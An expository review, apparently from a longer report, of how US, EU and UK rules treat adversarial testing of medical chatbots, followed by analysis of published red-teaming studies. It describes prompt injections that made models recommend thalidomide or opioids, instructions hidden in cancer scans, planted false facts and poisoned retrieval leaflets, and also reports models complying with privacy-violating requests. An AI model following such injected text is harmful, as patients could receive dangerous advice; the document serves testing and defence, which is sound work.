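For products that are medical devices, the main legal duty comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the ability to connect to the internet so broadly that a USB port is enough. A medical chatbot that runs on a remote server would easily meet that condition.

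The maker must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and the systems it works with are secure. It must also give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, supply updates, and list the device's software components. These duties apply when a company submits one of the main types of application to sell a device, so they do not cover a device that needs no application. The section does not mention prompt injection or data poisoning, or prescribe a particular test.

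FDA's guidance has more detail about testing. The current version dates from 3 February 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) describes it as a minor revision to match a new rule on quality management. FDA recommends that makers test:

- misuse cases, and malformed or unexpected inputs
- large numbers of random or damaged inputs, a method called *fuzz testing*
- chains of vulnerabilities that an attacker could use together
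- the whole product, by having skilled testers try to break in, which is called *penetration testing*.

The penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence, the scope and duration of the work, the methods and the findings. FDA also recommends testing again at regular intervals after release, for example every year.

In FDA's guidance, "should" means recommended, not required, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. The recommendations still matter because FDA decides whether the product may be sold. The agency gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. FDA might ask for more test data and would probably refuse to clear the product if the data were inadequate.

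A good tester could apply this guidance to a language model by treating a jailbreak as a misuse case and including a planted referral letter in the penetration test. But FDA's list of tests includes neither, and a tester who followed it literally could scan the code and send thousands of damaged files without ever trying to manipulate the model with text. FDA's request for an analysis of harm to many patients fits language models better. The pharmacy could use it to show what would happen if someone altered a leaflet that the chatbot retrieves for every customer taking a common medicine.

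The guidance fits language models worst where it deals with changes to a product. FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connections alone as unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it asks for less documentation in such cases. This makes sense for a program that calculates a dose, but retraining a language model can change how it responds to jailbreaks without altering any connections, and a maker might reasonably think that the lighter category applies. FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still raise the issue.

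### FDA's proposals on AI

On 7 January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that would have makers of cyber devices address seven AI risks, including some attacks. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the risks as data poisoning, *model evasion* (using adversarial inputs to make a model give a wrong result), data leakage, stealing a model or reconstructing its training data, overfitting, bias, and performance that drifts over time.

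Prompt injection is not among the seven, but Blue Goat Cyber, which sells device security services, lists it among the AI threats that it says FDA now expects applicants to address. An applicant who relied on vendors' summaries could therefore misunderstand what FDA wrote. The same company's explainer, reviewed in October 2026, still describes the document as a draft for comment whose proposals are not current requirements. In a presentation, FDA (2025) also used the word "proposes" for the draft's recommendations.

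Even so, the draft seems to have affected how FDA reviews products. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning. The firm links this increase to the draft and to FDA's recognition of AAMI CR515:2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation's report on the security of machine-learning devices. The firm sees only its own clients' applications and has an interest in selling advice about them. But if its account is right, device makers may have to answer questions about an attack before any binding rule covers it.

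FDA addressed chatbots more directly in August 2026, when it released the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Innolitics, the paper proposes ten kinds of benchmark test. One checks whether a device stays within its permitted scope under adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the subject. A device that refuses too many legitimate questions would also fail. The tests would apply to the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, because testing the underlying model alone reveals little about the product's own instructions, filters and tools.

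The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. FDA suggests that patient-facing functions may deserve a higher rating because patients cannot check the output, and that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make directive advice less directive. It also proposes that companies set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing, and that the people judging the answers be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Such testing would give much stronger evidence than the fifty failed attacks by the supplier's own staff in the earlier clinic example.

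One riskier idea in the paper, which FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has lobbied for this exchange since 2024, argues that a study before launch captures one version of the model at one moment, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. The argument is good for ordinary errors, which sampling can catch, but weaker for attacks, because an attacker may strike rarely, choose his moment, and do his damage before anyone reviews the sample. Monitoring after release should therefore add to adversarial testing before release rather than replace it.

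The paper does not change any rules. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA (2026) set a comment deadline of 19 October 2026.

FDA also has little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. Both accounts can be true if UpDoc was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive did not count a product in which the language model handles only the conversation. Either way, FDA has made too few decisions to show how much adversarial testing it will demand.

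### The European Union

The EU's AI Act addresses adversarial attacks, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. The Medical Device Regulation already applies to makers of medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a *notified body* must assess it. The regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security, and to verify and validate it. It does not mention data poisoning or adversarial inputs.

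A device that needs a notified body's assessment is generally "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That last phrase is broad enough to include many jailbreaks and prompt injections.

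Article 15 is less clear about a patient who jailbreaks a chatbot he is entitled to use. He may not be an "unauthorised third party", even if jailbreaking it is forbidden. But the article's wording on inputs doesn't depend on who sends them, so a provider would be unwise to leave users out of its tests.

Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. This comes close to requiring a pass mark, but providers set the metrics and thresholds themselves.

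*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed these duties. Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The pharmacy's chatbot could therefore be on sale in Europe for almost two more years before Article 15 applies to it. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening the link between the AI Act and medical device law, so device makers' duties may not be settled even by the later date.

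Article 50 covers both the airline and the pharmacy. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Knowing this may make a customer more careful about relying on an answer, but it does not stop an attacker from changing the answer.

### The United Kingdom

Two NHS standards apply in England to health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts the system into use. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and oversight by a clinician trained in risk management. A hospital cannot meet DCB0160 just by filing its supplier's documents, because it must assess the risks of its own deployment, including those from the letters, records and booking tools the system uses there.

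Neither standard names adversarial attack or specifies a test for it, but both cover anything in the system that could harm a patient. A planted letter that changes the system's advice therefore belongs in the hazard log as much as an ordinary mistake does. It may be left out if the people keeping the log don't know about prompt injection. The standards also offer no method for estimating how likely such an attack is, and likelihood is half of the risk rating.

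The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and the regulator use real products to explore problems that existing rules handle badly. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Neither project requires anyone to test a chatbot. The regulations that bind device makers date from 2002, with later amendments, and were not written with language models in mind.

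### State laws on chatbots

Some US states regulate chatbots that fall outside FDA's oversight. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to *companion chatbots*, which keep up a human-like relationship with their users. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the bot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so the airline's bot should be exempt.

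SB 243 does not mention jailbreaks, but a protocol that works only on the first attempt would not protect a person in crisis who keeps rewording the question. An operator could check for this weakness by testing the protocol against persistent users, although the law does not specify such a test.

Another California law, AB 489, forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. It covers both a system's behavior and its maker's advertising. Users can sometimes get a bot to pose as a doctor, so this behavior is also worth testing for. States can also relax their rules, as Utah has done for automated prescription renewals.

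### What the standards add

Standards are mostly voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but regulators often accept them as evidence. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, covers risks from data and systems security, and its definition of foreseeable misuse includes intentional misuse. A maker that follows it therefore has good reason to consider jailbreaks, and must check that its safeguards work. But the maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard does not describe attacks on language models.

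ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, is an overview of methods, and its second, from 2023, is about formal verification. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give the definition of robustness that such methods usually try to prove. Take an input x with the correct label y, and choose a limit ε on how much an attacker may change it. The network f is robust at x if

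f(x′) = y for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

where f(x′) is the label the network chooses. A single x′ with the wrong label disproves the claim. The proof is therefore only as useful as the choice of distance. That choice is hard for a sentence, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also point out that certification takes a great deal of computation, and they recommend it for settings where safety or security is critical. A maker could perhaps apply it to a small input filter, but a proof about a whole chatbot is a much more distant prospect.

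The *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the most useful document for writing a threat model. The March 2025 version defines and classifies the known attacks, including poisoning, evasion, and direct and indirect prompt injection, and discusses the limits of the defences. An assessor can use it as a checklist when reviewing a supplier's test report, but it imposes no duties and sets no thresholds.

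European standards bodies are drafting a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282, to support Article 15 of the EU AI Act. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then, the draft shows where the requirements may be heading but gives no legal protection.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals govern their use of AI, protect data, monitor quality, assess risk and bias, and report safety events confidentially. It is voluntary and treats security mainly as data protection. A hospital could follow all of it without checking whether a letter in a patient's file can change what its AI assistant recommends.

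### Does any rule require adversarial testing?

No rule now in force in the US, EU or UK explicitly requires the maker of a medical language model to test for jailbreaks or prompt injection. People who study attacks on medical chatbots sometimes claim that no rule requires adversarial testing, and for these makers that is close to the truth today.

The law does require some adversarial testing. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general models, those classed as posing a "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This duty has applied since August 2025. Many medical products are built on such models, so the base model should already have been tested against deliberate attacks. But those tests are meant to reduce large-scale risks, and they will not show whether the pharmacy's chatbot can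 be manipulated into approving a dose.

US law arguably also requires the test indirectly. Section 524B requires a reasonable assurance that a device is secure. Prompt injection is a well-known way to change what a language model does, and it is hard to see how a maker could give that assurance without trying it or having equally good evidence. FDA can ask for such evidence and refuse an application that lacks it. This reasoning seems sound, but the maker of a medical chatbot cannot know how strictly FDA will apply it until the agency has decided more cases.

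For products outside device law, the claim is mostly right. The developer of a general chatbot that answers a patient's question about her tablets may have tested it extensively, but no medical regulator has required or checked that testing.

### Should regulators set a pass mark?

An attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes, which is a problem for any fixed pass mark. A fixed mark would still give companies a target, let buyers compare products, and prevent anyone from choosing a lenient threshold after seeing the results.

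If a regulator limits the share of attacks that may succeed, a company can pass by adding weak attacks to its test. Suppose the limit is 1%, and 3 of a company's 100 attacks succeed, so it fails. If it then adds 300 weak attacks and the chatbot resists them all, the rate falls to 3 in 400, or 0.75%, and the company passes with the same product. The regulator could prevent this by prescribing the attacks, but developers would then train their models to resist those attacks. Innolitics reports that FDA has a related worry about public benchmarks, which can end up in a model's training data or become so easy that every model does well.

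A single attack success rate also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does. A 1% rate might be tolerable if the attacks get the airline's bot to write a rude poem, but unacceptable if they get the pharmacy's chatbot to approve a fatal dose. And a developer can lower the rate by making the chatbot refuse more questions, which would leave honest patients without help.

These objections to one universal figure do not justify having no threshold. If a company decides what is acceptable only after testing, almost any result can look acceptable. A better rule would require the company to state and justify its threshold for each serious harm before testing. It would also require independent testers to choose the attacks and publish how they chose them. The regulator could then reject a threshold that was too weak. A few absolute requirements would also make sense where ordinary software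 can enforce them. For example, the airline's booking system should never release a record without the correct reference and surname, however the model behaves.

The table shows the position in October 2026. "None" in the last column means that the instrument gives no numerical limit for successful attacks.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Names adversarial attack? | Demands a test? | Pass mark? |
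|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Companies applying to sell internet-capable devices | Cybersecurity threats in general | Not by name; requires reasonable assurance of security | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Nobody, but it shows what FDA expects | Security attacks; its test list does not name prompt injection | Recommends misuse, fuzz and penetration tests | None |
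| FDA decision-support and wellness guidance, January 2026 | Nobody; explains which products FDA will oversee | No | No adversarial test | None |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Nobody; still a draft | Yes, including poisoning and evasion | Proposes that makers address these risks | None |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Nobody | Yes, including prompt injection | Suggests benchmark tests | Company would set criteria in advance |
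| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers of devices sold in the EU | Information security only | Verification and validation, no named attack | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, including poisoning and adversarial examples | Yes, though the provider chooses the tests | Provider sets thresholds |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | No | No | None |
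| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general models | Yes | Yes, adversarial testing of the model | None |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Manufacturers and users of health software | No | Hazard analysis and safety case, no named attack | None |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No | No adversarial test | None |
| California AB 489 | Developers and operators of AI that could pass for a licensed professional | No | No | None |
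| ISO 14971 | Voluntary, but regulators rely on it | Security and intentional misuse | Checks that safeguards work | Maker sets criteria |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Yes, as a threat to robustness | Describes methods | None |
| NIST taxonomy, March 2025 | Nobody | Yes, throughout | No | None |
| prEN 18282 (EU) | Nobody while it is a draft | Intended to support Article 15 | Not settled | Not settled |
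| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary, for hospitals | Data security in general | Recommends monitoring and risk assessment | None |

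## Testing a medical model with hostile inputs

No rule specifies which attacks the pharmacy should try on its medicines chatbot or how many may succeed, so its testers have to design the test themselves. The design largely determines what the result means. An attack success rate of 94% can mean that a model is dangerous, or that the testers assumed an attacker with powers that few real attackers have.

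### Building a fair test

The pharmacy can use its hazard list to write scenarios, each with a patient, a question and a specific harmful answer that an attacker might want. In one, a pregnant customer asks what to take for nausea, and the harmful answer is a drug that would damage the foetus. Clinicians should rate the harm of each scenario before the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to downgrade the ones the chatbot failed.

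Each attacked conversation needs a *matched control*, a conversation with the same patient and the same question but no hostile text. Models sometimes give bad advice on their own, and without controls the testers would blame the attack for ordinary mistakes. What they want to know is

effect of the attack = unsafe rate with the attack − unsafe rate without it

If a pharmacy's chatbot gives unsafe advice in 30% of attacked conversations and 25% of controls, the problem is mostly accuracy, and a better defence against injection would hardly help.

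The testers have to decide in advance what counts as an unsafe answer. Suppose the chatbot suggests a harmful drug but tells the customer to ask her doctor first. Some graders would call that unsafe and others wouldn't, so the team needs a rule for such cases.

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time. Repeating a test shows how much the safety of the replies varies. Testers also need more scenarios, because fifty runs with one pregnant customer don't show how the model would respond to a customer with kidney disease.

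Somebody then has to grade the answers, preferably two clinicians who don't know which conversations contained an attack. With thousands of answers, testers often use another language model as the grader, and then they have to check it against clinicians. Simple percentage agreement can mislead here. If two graders each call 95% of answers safe, they will agree on 90.5% of answers even if they grade at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

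κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such graders who agree on 92% of answers have a κ of only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Testers should continue the conversation after an unsafe answer, since many patients will ask whether the advice is safe. A model that corrects itself at that point does less harm than one that repeats the advice. Testers should also count how often the chatbot treats a harmless message as an attack. *The PIEE Cycle*, a published procedure for *red teaming* clinical models (attacking them to find their faults), records this false positive rate alongside the rate at which the model catches harmful content.

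Published tests can be much less thorough. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* reports that Med-Pal, a chatbot for questions about medication, responded appropriately to prompt injections and jailbreaks. The developers judged the replies by visual inspection, and the paper shows a random sample of them. A check like this may catch gross failures, but another team would find it hard to reproduce the judgement or compare it with results for a different product.

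### A worked example from Korea

Most of these steps appear in the Korean study whose harm levels came up earlier, Lee, Jun and colleagues' *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025). Five board-certified clinicians agreed on the level of harm for the 12 scenarios. The herbal remedy was red ginseng, and the drug that can suppress breathing was the opioid oxycodone, for patients with a severe cough. The top harm level was broader than the newspaper account suggested. It included oxycodone for a headache or toothache and a dangerous combination of another opioid with an antidepressant, as well as thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy.

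Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment at turn 3. The researchers' program added an injection to that request. For the milder scenarios, the injection used details of the patient's case to make a bad recommendation look reasonable. For the most harmful ones, it supplied invented research or guidelines attributed to reputable sources. The attack succeeded if the model's recommendation at turn 4 was unsafe or contraindicated. The patient then asked about safety, and the researchers recorded whether the model still gave the bad advice at turn 6.

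The team tested three small, cheap models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each of 12 scenarios three times per model with the injection and three times without, giving 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 conversations (94.4%), while only 4 controls (3.7%) contained an unsafe recommendation. The difference of about 91 percentage points is far too large for ordinary error to explain. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe recommendation in every attacked conversation. Claude gave it in 30 of 36 and refused all three times to recommend thalidomide.

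The bad advice was still there at turn 6 in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%). It persisted in 31 of 36 conversations with Gemini (86%), 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini (83%) and 14 of 36 with Claude (39%). Korea JoongAng Daily incorrectly reported that it persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models.

The controls also reduce the estimated effect of the attack on opioid advice. At turn 6, half of the attacked opioid conversations still contained the bad recommendation, but so did 10 of the 36 controls, so the attack added about 22 percentage points. Lee and colleagues call the control answers only mildly inappropriate, but a hospital worried about opioid advice from these models would still need to address it even without an attack.

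The article's figures by level of harm don't match its list of scenarios. Each scenario had nine attacked conversations, three for each of three models, so readers can calculate the totals.

| Level of harm | Scenarios | Attacked conversations implied | Successes implied | Successes as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 27 (100%) | 27 of 27 |
| High | 4 | 36 | 33 (91.7%) | 42 of 45 |
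| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 42 (93.3%) | 33 of 36 |

The implied successes follow from the six failed attacks, of which three involved thalidomide and three involved oxycodone for coughs and flu-like illness. Someone seems to have swapped the top two rows when writing up the results. The journal doesn't appear to have published a correction. The article also reports four unsafe control answers in total but only one in its breakdown by scenario type, and its main text doesn't identify who or what graded the answers.

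None of this undermines the main result, since no plausible miscount would close the gap between 102 and 4. But the better figure to quote for the most dangerous scenarios is 93.3%, not the 91.7% in the abstract and most press coverage. Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts* mistakenly gives 94.4%, the rate for all scenarios, as the rate for moderate and high-risk cases.

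In October 2025, the team also tested three flagship models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only the scenario of the pregnant patient with nausea. This time the program put hidden instructions in front of the patient's first message, imitating malicious code in her browser. The models recommended thalidomide in 14 of 15 attacked runs and in none of the 15 control runs. In the one failed attack, Claude started to follow the injected content and then corrected itself.

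### What the Korean result supports

The three small models were already old when the article came out in December 2025. Lee and colleagues say that health services with little money commonly use such models, which is a fair reason to test them. The results for the flagship models are more relevant to a new product, but they come from one scenario and an attack that the team had refined after its earlier experiments. They show that these models could be made to recommend a notorious drug to a pregnant woman, but not how often other attacks would work or whether the same attack would work for other drugs.

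The bigger problem is that the attacker controls code in the patient's browser, so he can probably change what she reads as well as what she sends. Lee and colleagues mention altered responses from the model's API as one possible route. If so, he could replace the chatbot's answer with his own, and no improvement to the model would stop him. He might still prefer injection, because the model would then write fluent advice tailored to the patient and answer her follow-up questions consistently with it. But the injected answers would have to pass the operator's output filter and would stay in its log, whereas a reply forged in the browser would avoid both.

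The test is therefore more useful to the pharmacy as evidence about the model than about browsers. It shows what the model does once hostile text reaches it in a patient's message. The same text might be more or less persuasive in a letter that the system retrieves, so the pharmacy would need to test that route separately. Lee and colleagues don't describe any input or output filters around the models, and they acknowledge that no clinician oversaw the answers.

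They conclude that it is premature to let patients use medical language models. This goes further than the evidence, since a product with good filters and no access to outside documents might do much better. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that an operator can't rely on the model itself to reject hostile text. Other work supports this too. For example, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that a prompt-based attack cut GPT-4's rate of recommending vaccines from 100% to 4%.

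### Instructions hidden in medical images

Hospitals regularly receive scans from outside radiologists, on discs or through shared servers, so a third party can plant text in an image without access to anyone's browser. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed and clearly visible cancers. The images were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides, with three of each. The team asked each model to describe the image, and in the attacked versions added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

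The instruction was in the text request, in the image itself, or in another image just before it. Instructions in images were large and clear, tiny, or so faint that a person would probably overlook them. The team repeated each combination three times and reports 594 attacks in total. The table gives the share of cancers that each model missed.

| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack | Attack success rate as reported |
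|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The last column is roughly the second minus the first, so Clusmann and colleagues' attack success rate already excludes ordinary errors. Lee and colleagues did not exclude them, and by their definition GPT-4o's rate here would be 89% instead of 67%. Headline rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking what each one counts.

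The first column is also worrying, because a model that misses between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers shouldn't be reading scans even if nobody attacks it. No careful hospital would have allowed this use in 2025, but the study is valuable because it shows that this route of attack works. Tiny or faint text was about as harmful as large text for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models, perhaps because they couldn't read it.

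The team tried telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer for malicious content, and doing both. None of these defenses helped three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. This is a real improvement, but every image in the study contained a cancer, so a model that reported a lesion in every picture would have scored perfectly. Including healthy images would have shown whether the instructions made Claude more resistant to the attacks or just more likely to report lesions.

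A scoping review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classes this study as not mimicking real-world use, because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. That criticism would be reasonable for a test of ordinary errors, but it seems misplaced for a security test, since attackers misrepresent things on purpose. The better test of realism is whether someone with a motive could get the altered image into the hospital's system, and Clusmann and colleagues describe several ways this could happen.

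### False facts without any instruction

An attacker can insert a false statement for the model to treat as true. A filter that screens for instructions won't block the statement, because it contains none.

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave these to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real. Across models and settings, the failure rate ranged from 50% to 82%. An instruction designed to discourage such errors reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Setting the models' randomness to zero made no significant difference.

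The scoping review raises the same objection to this study, but a typing error or a garbled transcript can also put a false detail in a file, so the results are relevant to ordinary safety too. They are weaker evidence about harm, because a patient may come to no harm from a model that explains a non-existent syndrome if the rest of its advice is sound. A 66% failure rate on this measure could be less serious than a 5% rate of fatal recommendations.

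A larger study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used advice that could directly mislead a clinician. HealthManagement.org's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* describes how two physicians inserted one false recommendation, such as cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers also used 140 pieces of health misinformation from public forums and a set of simulated cases. They asked each model whether the text contained anything medically wrong or fabricated.

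The models accepted the false content nearly a third of the time. The rate was close to half for discharge notes, much higher than for forum posts. Formal clinical writing evidently makes a false claim more convincing to a model or harder for it to detect. The researchers also supported the claims with ten kinds of bad argument. Appeals to popularity cut acceptance to about one in eight, but appeals to authority raised it. An attacker who can write to a patient's file would naturally appeal to authority, since letters from specialists already sound authoritative.

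The test may understate the problem, because the researchers asked the models to look for false content, while a busy clinician would simply ask for a summary. One model seemed to accept almost no false claims, but only because it had declined to answer in the required format, which shows why testers need to count refusals separately. Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) accepted over 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

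Reports of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, gives more than a million prompts and nine models. HealthManagement.org gives more than 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, as do a commentary on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website and a scholarly article, *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. The larger figures are more likely to be right because three separate accounts give them. The press release may have drawn on an earlier version of the study.

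### Poisoned documents in the retrieval system

The pharmacy's chatbot answers from leaflets that a program retrieves. For an attacker to harm a customer through this route, he has to get a false leaflet into the collection, the program has to retrieve it, and the model has to follow it. The probability of a harmful answer to a given question is

P(planted) × P(retrieved, if planted) × P(followed, if retrieved)

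Suppose the attacker has planted his leaflet, the program retrieves it for one in 20 questions about a certain drug, and the model follows it in 40% of those cases. Then 2% of questions about the drug get a harmful answer, which is 200 harmful answers if customers ask 10,000 such questions.

In a February 2026 preprint, *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues studied the last of the three factors. They wrote 500 hospital cases, each with a question that a clinical guideline could answer. For each case, they gave 21 models two excerpts, a genuine one and a copy with one harmful or misleading change, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

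The order of the excerpts mattered more than their content. The models chose the first excerpt about 73% of the time. They chose the genuine excerpt in 82.3% of decisions when it came first, but in only 36.7% when the altered copy came first. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's stated reason was that the excerpts were equivalent, although one might have lost a drug warning that the other still had. An attacker would therefore benefit a great deal from getting a document to the top of the search results. An operator could check for this weakness with little effort by running each question twice, with the documents in opposite orders, and seeing whether the answer changes.

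According to the preprint, models did worst where the change was most dangerous. They preferred the altered copy in 61.7% of cases when it lacked a drug warning and about 54% when it contained a wrong dose, but only 11.9% when its label marked it as out of date. This would be an important finding if it held up, because it would mean that models are better at detecting problems in the label than errors in the medical content, but the counts behind it are inconsistent. The ten kinds of change add up to 12,002 decisions and 5,616 wrong choices, although the whole study had only 10,500 decisions and 4,266 wrong choices. Counting some cases under more than one kind might explain the excess, but the preprint says each copy had a single change. The overall rate of wrong choices and the effect of order are consistent with each other and look more reliable.

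Omar and colleagues also tested the choice between documents without retrieval. The model always had the genuine excerpt to compare with the false one and could not reject both. In a real system, the false leaflet might be the only one the program found, which would make the false information harder for the model to detect. But a well-run pharmacy would let very few people add leaflets. A pharmacy can estimate the first two factors only on its own system, by testing who can plant harmless marked documents and counting how often customers' questions bring them up.

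### Attacks that adapt, and newer models

All the tests so far used attacks prepared in advance, but a real attacker reads the reply and tries something else. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated this kind of attacker. Their program changes a medical question that a model has answered correctly, for instance by adding a distracting story, a physiologically impossible detail, or a remark that invites a common error of judgement. If the model still answers correctly, the program reads the reply and chooses another change, for up to five rounds.

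On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a median of 94% of previously correct answers became wrong. Even the most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed 69% of the time. The team then used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, such as "refer to emergency department". In each of 192 cases, the program tried to make the model break a criterion it had previously met. The six best models broke the criterion 76% of the time on average. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on these cases before the attack, at 42%, but resisted the attack no better than the others.

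These rates are alarming, but they probably overstate the effect of the attacks somewhat. The team kept only answers that were right the first time, and because models answer partly at random, some would have been wrong if the team had asked the same question again. Running five rounds gave the model more chances to make a mistake. A wrong answer to an exam question also doesn't show that a patient would be harmed. The most effective change to the exam questions was to invert them, for example by asking what is *not* the treatment. Errors on inverted questions show poor reading, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from them. The HealthBench results are more relevant to the pharmacy, because many of the criteria describe something a patient needs.

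For the study's privacy test, the team wrote 81 requests that would break health privacy law if a model complied. Without any attack, the models complied with an average of 86% of them. Telling the models to follow privacy law reduced this to 67%. At a hospital using such a model, honest staff could cause privacy violations through ordinary requests.

For its grading, the study relied on language models. On privacy, the automatic grader agreed closely with clinicians, with a κ of 0.952. The grader for false medical statements was much weaker, with an accuracy of 82%, so the team adjusted its results with a standard correction:

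true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a grader catches 83% of false statements and wrongly flags 20% of sound answers. If it flags 25% of a chatbot's answers, only about 8% of all its answers actually contain false statements. Testers who don't correct for the grader's errors can seriously misjudge a product, particularly a good one, for which most flags will be false alarms.

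UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (October 2026) describes another test, MedGuard, a set of 1,000 expert-checked questions on fairness, privacy, resilience, robustness and truthfulness. Researchers including Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia put the questions to 16 models, all of which did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on MedGuard. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and beat the four models they were compared with, notably on fairness and on resisting manipulation. Instructions to behave safely brought only small and inconsistent gains. Such instructions also had mixed results in the image study and the invented-detail study, which suggests that operators shouldn't rely on them as a main defence.

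Much of MedGuard does not involve an attacker. Its worst result was an average score of 0.11 for treating patients of different races equally. Predictions changed when the researchers altered only the patient's race or ethnicity. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence about general trustworthiness than about adversarial robustness.

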